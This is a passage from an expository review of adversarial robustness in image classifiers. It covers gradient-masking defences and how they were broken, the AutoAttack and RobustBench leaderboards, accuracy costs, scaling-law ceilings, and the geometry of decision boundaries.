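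Other defences have the same effect. Some round the pixel values, which turns a slope into flat steps, and some add randomness, so the gradient differs on every run. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found ways around both in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). For rounding, the attacker uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the network unchanged in the forward direction but replaces the rounding step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a preprint that surveys evaluation methods, these attacks broke seven defences from the ICLR 2018 conference.

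Adversarial training outlasted these defences because it changes the network's weights so that a gradient search finds less to exploit, rather than obstructing the attacker. Masking can still occur, as it did when Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. A longer search during training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found masking even in TRADES, at certain settings of the batch size, learning rate and trade-off parameter.

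The same mistake recurs in new defences. Purification uses an image generator to clean up an image before the classifier sees it, and for a time it appeared to work well. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues (2025) defeated it by computing the gradient through the generator correctly and sampling the generator's random choices often enough.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that anyone could run the same strong attack without tuning it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes their description of it as a "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent ensemble of attacks". *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks in the ensemble:

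1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size, which shrinks when progress stalls.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed at one wrong class at a time.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

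The second attack deals with the masking in the example above. In its simplest form, its loss is minus the gap between the correct score and the best wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, where 5 is the correct class's score, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss, so the attacker still has a gradient to follow. Square Attack covers cases where gradients don't help.

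An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly before the attacks and none of the four attacks causes a misclassification. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published defences, all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers generally exclude defences that use randomness or that run an optimisation while classifying, because RobustBench's experience is that these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They also welcome adaptive attacks, which somebody has designed against one particular defence, and they publish the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained as the "best known" figure. These are some of the CIFAR-10 entries in April 2026,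 for ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm:

| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Largest WideResNet (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
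| The same with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

AutoAttack seems close to the best that current attackers can do against plain adversarially trained networks. The leaderboard's PGD-trained network scores less than two points below what Mądry and colleagues measured with their own attack in 2017. When researchers ran a further attack on eleven CIFAR-10 entries of this kind, scores fell by at most another 0.13 points. Meanwhile, four defences published in 2019 and 2020 score between 0.00% and 1.35%, barely better than no defence.

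The neural ODE block and MeanSparse were each added to an adversarially trained network and appeared to improve it under AutoAttack, but further evaluation put both below the original networks. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, which also creates flat regions where an attacker has no gradient to follow. Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, the technique from 2018, cut its score on CIFAR-10 to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network it modifies. A second CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without it, and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard shows a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without it. The neural ODE network scored 64.20%, compared with 66.56% for the original. RobustBench flags AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE and for k-winners-take-all, but not for MeanSparse,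 so the automatic warning misses some cases.

One entry, a small network from 2020 trained on guaranteed bounds, has an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on the same test images, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### How much came from data

The leaderboard also roughly shows where the progress came from. Better training procedures raised robust accuracy on one architecture, WideResNet-34-10, from 44.04% with PGD training to 53.08% with TRADES and 58.04% with a method published in 2022, all without extra images. The networks above 70% are mostly larger, and were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of images produced by image generators.

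Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the same vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, for the same number of epochs on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With only the real CIFAR-10 training set, it classified 77.2% of unaltered images correctly and 56.9% under 40 steps of PGD. With nine synthetic images for every real one, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 points, so a shortage of data had limited both for this network. By comparison, tuning the TRADES trade-off parameter changed robust accuracy by less than one point.

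### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on hardened networks usually report clean accuracy without saying how well an ordinary network of the same design would do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes 186 hardened networks from four RobustBench leaderboards and matches 184 of them to ordinary counterparts. For each pair, it subtracts the ordinary network's clean accuracy from the hardened network's. In 94 of the pairs, the ordinary network has a related architecture because nobody has published the accuracy of the exact one.

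| Leaderboard | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points | −7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points | −4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points | −13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points | −8.52 (30 networks) |

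The ImageNet figure is the most trustworthy, because each hardened network there is matched with an ordinary network of exactly the same design. The CIFAR-10 baselines are less reliable. Bunzel lists an accuracy of 96.0% for the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but RobustBench lists 94.78%. For the much larger WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel lists only 95.34%, a figure taken from a smaller network of the same family. Differences of this size hardly affect the average gap of 7.59 points, but they matter a lot for the best recent networks, whose gap may be only two or three points.

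The averages also describe a catalogue going back to 2018 more than they describe what hardening costs now. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks include the provably trained one with 44.73% clean accuracy and several failed defences with almost no robustness. Bunzel's breakdown by year shows the cost shrinking. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of hardened networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65%. (A figure caption in the paper claims that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, which its own tables contradict.)

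Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 network uses MeanSparse and has 93.6% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the best known value, 73.10%, is the better figure to use. His most robust ImageNet network, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may also be overstated.

Networks with matched architectures can still differ in their data and training time, so a gap in accuracy between them is not purely an effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 entries use extra data, which would probably have made an ordinary network more accurate too. For those entries, the comparison may understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses.

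### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would be enough to solve CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, in 238 training runs. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a score that is 0 when generated images statistically match real ones and rises as they get worse.

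Adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues count an ordinary step as about three forward passes through the network. An adversarial step takes about 27, of which about 20 are for ten steps of PGD, one is for the attack's reference output on the clean image, and six are for the TRADES update.

To the results they fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

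L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. B′ and E′ depend on image quality: B′ = B(1 + FID)^s and E′ = E(1 + FID)^t, where the exponents s and t are fitted. With perfect synthetic images, the remaining loss is E, estimated at 0.48. A second formula, which treats quality in a more complicated way, gives 0.52.

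Within the range of the experiments, the formula accurately predicted the losses of networks trained on two generator settings that were not used to fit it. According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using about the same total compute, and it scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Their biggest run trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples and produced the 73.71% in the table above.

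The long-range predictions are much less encouraging, with robust accuracy rising slowly and leveling off near 90%. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The study's best network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

This extrapolation covers almost nine orders of magnitude, and a formula that fits well at one end could be badly wrong at the other. The formula predicts the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, so the researchers had to convert it into accuracy with a separate fit. The prediction also assumes the same recipe throughout. A better architecture or training method would follow a different curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress requires such an improvement. Their result is good evidence that scaling this recipe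 is a poor way to reach 90%, but weaker evidence that 90% is the limit.

### People's labels for the attacked images

The researchers also tested whether the ceiling came from the benchmark. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it got wrong before any attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

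The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on average than on the unaltered versions, and each person's was at least 21% lower. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers agreed on a class other than the original label, and the pictures clearly no longer match that label. For example, people no longer see a horse in one image labelled "horse". The rest were too ambiguous to label. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%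 and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

For about 7% of the test images, the attack found a point within the permitted box where the original label no longer fits, so some of the benchmark's "failures" are faults in the stated specification. Preliminary checks suggested that the attacks used in training also create invalid images.

The exact numbers are less certain. The human participants were three colleagues on a research team, a very small sample, and they knew the purpose of the study. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels on a side, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. The reported accuracies imply that people would have made roughly a third of their errors on the unaltered images anyway. The attacks were also designed to fool a network, so the human figure of 90.46% does not measure how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool them. The scaling-law ceiling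 depends on different assumptions, so its agreement with the human figure could be partly luck.

The proposal to drop the images that AutoAttack can make invalid is reasonable but incomplete. The researchers identified those images by attacking one network, and dropping them can only raise that network's score. An attack on a different network might make other images invalid. It would be fairer to bar the attack from using altered images that no longer fit their label, but people would then have to judge new images for every network.

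### Results since 2024

Later results have improved on the 2024 record only slightly. In April 2026, the WideResNet from Bartoldson and colleagues still had the highest best-known robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which had no entries from after 2024. Wu and colleagues report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy for a large vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard. These figures are 2.08 and 1.26 points higher than the WideResNet's.

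Size and training time both contributed. A smaller transformer trained for 2,000 epochs scored 71.31% under AutoAttack. The larger version scored 72.17% after the same number of epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues compared trade-off settings using test accuracy, which may inflate the result slightly, and they did not report an adaptive attack. Still, they used standard adversarial training with no added component that might hide the gradient, and networks trained this way have usually kept their AutoAttack scores. The result fits the prediction of slow growth, but a gain of one or two points over about a year is little evidence for or against a ceiling at 90%.

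### Weaker perturbations near the decision boundary

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) changed the training rule, rather than the data or scale, by varying the strength of the attack from one training image to another. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how to train on correctly classified images close to the network's decision boundary. Some gave these images more weight, and others attacked them less.

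Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of ε = 8/255. They counted an image as near the boundary if a perturbation of at most 0.8/255 could change the network's prediction. They then reduced the training perturbation for those images to 0.8/255 or zero. This hardly changed the network's final robustness, but it did affect clean accuracy, which improved with a suitable small perturbation. When they reduced the perturbation for all the other images instead, robustness fell sharply.

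They conclude that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary make the boundary more complicated without improving the network's performance on new images. They trace this to a mismatch between the inputs and the network's internal representation of them. The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. To count as robust in the test, an image must be at least 8/255 from the boundary, and these images start less than a tenth of that distance away. If few images like them ever end up that far from the boundary, how the network trains on them will barely affect the score. Robust accuracy at a single radius would also miss any improvement at smaller radii.

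Their full method combines the weaker perturbations with an extra loss term. This term takes two randomly varied copies of an image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, and attacks both. It trains the network so that its output on a blend of the attacked copies matches the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies. On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 83.69%, compared with 82.92% for PGD training, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.94%, compared with 46.74%. Accuracy rose by 2.56 points against the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older attack that Wang and colleagues ran by itself, which is more than twice the gain under AutoAttack.

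Clean and robust accuracy rose together, which shows that a uniform ε is not the best rule even for passing a test at that same ε. But the revised rule depends on where the network's current boundary lies, so any error in the boundary carries over to the rule. Nobody checked whether the attacked images still matched their labels.

### Other norms and unfamiliar perturbations

Hardening a network against one perturbation set does not guarantee robustness to another. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, the L∞ box of radius 8/255 and the L2 ball of radius 0.5 each contain perturbations that the other excludes. An attacker limited to the box can change every value by 8/255, which gives an L2 length of 1.74, too large for the ball. The ball allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about sixteen times the box's limit.

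Hardening in one norm can even reduce the distance to the boundary in another. In the two-weight model from the previous section, training against L∞ attacks changed the weights from (3, 1) to (3, 0). For a linear model, the distances from the input to the decision boundary are easy to calculate. (The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.)

| Norm | Distance with weights (3, 1) | Distance with weights (3, 0) |
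|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| L2 | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| L1 | 0.233 | 0.200 |

After hardening, an L∞ attacker needs a larger perturbation to fool the model, but L2 and L1 attackers need a smaller one, because the hardened model depends entirely on one feature and they can concentrate the whole perturbation on it.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved L∞ adversarial training by changing the architecture and the training schedule, including adding a few convolutional layers at the network's input. The networks became more robust to L∞ attacks, and their robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which they had not trained on, increased even more. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was the most robust to L∞ attacks, but a vision transformer generalised best to L1 and L2 attacks. An L∞ leaderboard would therefore not identify the best network against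 an attacker who uses another norm.

Defences look weaker when tested against a wider range of attacks. Dai and colleagues (2023) built MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tests 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that the defences' average robustness across these attacks had improved, but that every network did worse than random guessing under the worst attack. Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 networks found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of perturbation, though this result comes from a single-author preprint.

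A worst-case score over many attacks and strengths is harsh, because a single weakness is enough to make it low. It also has the labelling problem that Bartoldson and colleagues found in a much smaller perturbation set. At the highest strengths, some altered images may no longer show the original object, and a below-chance score doesn't distinguish errors on those images from errors on images that people would still label correctly.

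## Direct measurements of decision boundaries

Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack crossed the decision boundary within a fixed radius, not how far away the boundary was, how sharply it bends or which class lies on the other side. An attack can measure all three if it searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's answer, rather than the highest loss within a ball. The search ends at the boundary, and the length of the change is an upper bound on the distance to it, because the search may miss a nearer crossing.

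When a decision boundary is flat, a search for mutually perpendicular directions that reach it finds few. In the two-weight model with weights (3, 1), the shortest route from the input to the boundary runs in the direction (−3, −1). A step at right angles to that, along (1, −3), runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries to consider for each input, so the search finds at most nine directions. If a ten-class network's boundary is close to an input in many more perpendicular directions than that, the boundary must bend.

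### Fifty directions from one image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for up to 50 such directions around each image:

1. Find the shortest change δ₁ that makes the network misclassify the image while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The search minimises a weighted sum of the length of δ₁ and the reciprocal of the cross-entropy loss.
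2. Find the shortest change δ₂ that does the same at right angles to δ₁.
3. Continue, keeping each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Pick 100 random directions in the space that these changes span, and find where the boundary crosses each one.

They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, which all the networks being compared classified correctly. The main comparison is between two ResNet-50 networks of the same design, one trained in the ordinary way and one adversarially with a perturbation size of 0.5. Distances are L2 lengths. The paper gives its results as accuracies, and dividing these by each network's clean accuracy gives the number of images, out of 100, whose boundary was further away than a given length:

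| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Hardened, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Hardened, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, alters each by 0.0018, which is less than half a step in an 8-bit image. For the ordinary network, the median distance to the nearest boundary was only slightly more than 0.1. Adversarial training raised the median to between 0.5 and 1, although the abstract could be read as saying that distances shrink. The boundary was still within 0.5 of 28 images, even though the network was trained to give a constant answer within that distance of every training image.

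More surprisingly, for every one of the 100 images, the ordinary network's boundary was within 0.5 in ten directions at right angles to each other. The distance kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, where the changes to the image were still hard to see. For the hardened network, they became noticeable at about the twentieth. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea, which they trace to Szegedy and colleagues, that adversarial examples are isolated points.

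The boundary also tended to stay close in the random directions between the fifty. But the researchers counted a crossing only if it occurred at legal pixel values, which in some subspaces left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the hardened one. The omitted crossings are mostly distant, so the averages make the boundary look closer than it is in a typical direction. The fifty directions are also under 2% of the 3,072 available. On MNIST digits, where most pixels are already close to black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

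The comparison between training methods is more reliable. Two ordinary networks of different designs, a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet, had almost the same boundary distances. Their hardened versions differed more from each other, but each differed much more from its ordinary counterpart. Each CIFAR-10 network was trained only once, though five runs on MNIST gave similar results.

### Images that the boundary approaches

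The average distance from images to the decision boundary can rise even as the boundary moves closer to some of them. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tracked the boundary during adversarial training and found that it moved closer to many images that were already near it. A weight update that moves the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. The paper's method, DyART, prioritizes the images closest to the boundary, and it improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet.

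That choice conflicts with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which weakening the attack on images near the boundary barely reduced robustness. One rule moves the boundary away from those images, while the other mostly leaves them alone.

According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the boundary moves closer to both training and test images during ordinary training, even after the error rate is low. Adversarial training greatly reduces this movement. With both kinds of training, misclassified images are on average closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they get closer as training continues. Paiton and colleagues measured only correctly classified images, so the distances they report describe the easier part of the test set.

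### Curvature

A sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r in every direction, and a flat surface has curvature 0. At each point, a boundary in a space of 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. The boundaries of networks with ReLU units are made of flat pieces joined at creases, so their curvature is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the creases. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth activation function and measured the curvature of their boundaries around 50 images, using ten of the perpendicular directions for each image.

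Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both close to the images and at points between pairs of test images. The difference between the two networks was larger in the directions the attack had found than in random ones. The ordinary network's boundary tended to bow away from the image, while the adversarially trained network's was closer to a plane. A smaller test on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions, gave similar results.

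Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) had already linked curvature to robustness in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. After they trained an ordinary ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples, cross-sections of its decision boundary became flatter, and the curvature of the loss around test images fell sharply. Simple attacks also became almost as effective as complex ones, because when the loss is close to linear, a single step takes an attacker most of the way to the point of highest loss within the allowed range. At ε = 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step FGSM attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

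The link follows from approximating the loss by a quadratic. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes, g the length of the loss gradient at the image, and ν the largest curvature of the loss. If the gradient points in the most curved direction, the shortest change that fools the network has length

(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = g = 1, the length is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. An attacker doesn't have to go as far when the slope gets steeper along the way. If the gradient doesn't point in the most curved direction, the formula is only a lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the alignment between the two directions averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it. A perfect match would score 1, and two random directions would score about 0.02.

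Flatness could still be a by-product of adversarial training that does nothing for robustness. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced the curvature directly. Their method, CURE, computes the loss gradient at an image and again a short step away in the direction that FGSM would take, and penalises the difference between the two. It never trains on the label at an attacked point. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with attacks of 20 PGD steps at ε = 8/255:

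| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved more than four-fifths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on both networks. A gradient-free attack was slightly less successful than PGD against the CURE-trained WideResNet, so there was no sign of gradient masking. These results are much better evidence that curvature affects robustness than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the curvature and then saw robustness change. But the penalty may also alter other things, such as the size of the gradient, and other effects of adversarial training may explain the 7.4-point gap on the ResNet-18. The tests also predate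 AutoAttack, which might have lowered all the accuracies measured under attack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the curvature of the loss, whereas Paiton's team calculated the curvature of the decision boundary itself. The loss can be curved where the boundary is flat, as with the logistic loss of a linear model. The newer measurement by Paiton's team therefore confirms the older finding with a different quantity. The team checked their formula on spheres, where the right answer is 1/r. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of 150, and a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues had an error of 0.1. Nine correct curvatures and one spurious zero would produce an error of exactly 0.1, and one spurious zero would hardly matter among 3,072 values.

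Hardening also alters which small changes to an image affect a network most. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) searched for smooth distortions to which ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks respond differently, then applied them to new images and new networks. The distortions separated ordinary networks from three kinds of hardened network by 0.99 to 1.22 on the paper's scale, but separated PGD networks from TRADES networks by only 0.28.

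### The classes nearby

Each of the 50 directions leads into another class. Paiton and colleagues calculated the entropy of the distribution of these classes for each original label. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if the directions spread evenly over all the other classes. On the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten labels. For deer, it rose from 1.41 to 1.98, while for ships it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. The researchers conclude that nearness to the boundary carries less information about meaning after adversarial training.

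This is the weakest of their findings. On the WideResNet, entropy rose for only six of the ten labels, and the average rise was 0.07, compared with 0.18 on the ResNet-50. For cats, entropy rose by 0.41 on one network and fell by 0.12 on the other. Each label had ten images.

Entropy also ignores which classes are involved. If the directions around a cat image lead equally often to dogs, deer, frogs and horses, its entropy is higher than if nearly all of them lead to trucks, even though the first arrangement makes more sense. Some of the paper's own pictures are also evidence against its interpretation. When the hardened network mistook altered boats for cars, the changes had added shapes that looked like wheels.

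Those pictures also show that distance is a limited measure of correctness. The hardened network changed its classification of both a ship altered by a distance of 1.12 and a horse altered by a distance of 1.2. The altered horse is still clearly a horse, so that change is a clear sensitivity error. The altered ship could pass for a car at first glance, so that change is not clearly an error, and moving the boundary further out for the ship might make the network worse.

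### How far a class region spreads

The measurements so far start from photographs, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how much of the whole input space a network assigns to a class. They define a class region, which they call a "perceptual manifold", as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the class's probability, and stop once it passes 0.9.

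They estimate the region's dimension from the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three equal variances give an estimated dimension of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4 because most of the spread is in one direction. The second estimate, called two-nearest-neighbour, uses the ratio of the distances from a sample to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. For a surface of dimension d, half of these ratios are below 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so with a million samples the results for networks are lower bounds.

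| Source of the images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary WideResNet | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Salvatore's team argue that this explains adversarial examples. If a class region spreads through nearly all 3,072 dimensions, every image must be close to it. They work this out for a simple case in which the region is an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Two random points in the unit cube differ by 1/6 per dimension on average, in squared distance. In the D − d dimensions where the ellipsoid has no extent, none of this difference can be made up. In the other d dimensions, the ellipsoid's radius R covers part of it:

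squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when d is 3,072, for the radii they chose.

The formula gives the right direction but overestimates the distance. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, but Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary in ordinary networks was typically a little over 0.1 away. The largest change allowed at ε = 8/255 has a length of only 1.74, so an attacker still couldn't reach an ellipsoid that fills all the dimensions from most points. Real class regions must be much more intricate than ellipsoids to come so close to every photograph.

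The researchers then measured 18 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions with lower dimension, by both estimates, and the path from random noise to those regions was longer. Distances from photographs, measured for the truck class, followed the same pattern. The correlation between dimension and robustness also held on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

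Even the most robust networks had class regions that spread much more widely than photographs do, and the main directions of spread matched those of photographs hardly better than chance. In photographs, the power at each spatial frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, because broad patches dominate fine detail. Samples from ordinary networks had equal power at all frequencies, like white noise, and the spectra of samples from robust networks fell between those of white noise and photographs. Most samples still looked like noise, except for those from a few of the lowest-dimensional regions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and the participation ratios of those regions were between 80 and 140.

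### Whether spread explains fragility

The figures of 10 and 3,060 dimensions are not comparable, because the first comes from a collection of photographs and the second from images that started as noise. People would still call a cat photograph a cat after a faint change in any of its 3,072 pixel values, so the set of images they accept as cats also extends in every dimension, though not very far in most. A fair comparison would need people to judge samples drawn in the same way. Nobody would call the noise-like samples cats with 90% confidence, so the classifier does disagree with people about them, but this doesn't show that the dimensions of its cat region and theirs differ by a factor of 300.

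The figure of 3,060 also comes largely from the starting points. Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072, or about 3,063 when estimated from a million samples. If a slight change to the noise is enough to make a network confident, the resulting images will have nearly the same ratio. The measurement shows that an image the network confidently classifies as "cat" lies close to almost any random image, which is important, but it is weak evidence about the region's true dimension. Strictly, the class region of any continuous network has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9.

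The threshold is also a problem because robust networks are less confident than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of 95% or more, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps many of those images in their class regions. Robust networks usually give 60% to 70%, so the same threshold excludes most of the images they classify correctly. Lower confidence can shrink a class region without moving the decision boundary. If all the scores of a two-class network are halved, the boundary stays where it was, but only inputs that previously had a probability above 98.8% now pass 0.9. As the region shrinks, its distance from every image outside it grows or stays the same. Some of the correlation across the 18 networks could therefore reflect lower confidence rather than a better boundary. Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 on ImageNet, still well above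 the robust networks' usual confidence. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence would be a better test.

Missing data may matter less. Sampling failed for the dog class in one highly robust network and the horse class in another. In other robust networks, these classes are among those with the lowest-dimensional regions, so including them would probably have strengthened the correlation.

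The data don't fully support the central claim that robustness requires class regions with dimensions close to those of human concepts. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet the participation ratio for its frog region was 3,016, almost the same as for an ordinary network. The network's lowest ratio was 1,397, for dogs. Evidently, a network can gain a good deal of robustness while its class regions still spread through most of the space.

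*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an older paper, found the opposite trend in its estimates. It cut through the input space with random flat slices of different dimensions. A low-dimensional slice will usually hit a large class region but miss a small one, so the dimension at which slices start to hit provides an estimate of the region's size. Networks that were more accurate, and networks that were more robust to data corruption, had higher-dimensional class regions. Corruption such as blur or random noise is different from an attack, so the two results can both be true. Together they show that a lower dimension does not go with every kind of robustness.

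The 18 networks also differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both robustness and the spread of the class regions. None had been trained to reduce that spread. An experiment like the one with CURE would show whether reducing the spread makes networks harder to fool. It would penalise the spread directly during training and then attack the resulting network.

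## Experiments on which features a network has learned

Boundary measurements show how close an input is to being misclassified, but they don't explain why the boundary is where it is. Its position could be an accident of training, or it could follow patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, argues that such patterns exist and cause much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Its experiments change the training images but use a standard training method, so any gain in robustness has to come from the data.

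### Useful, robust and non-robust features

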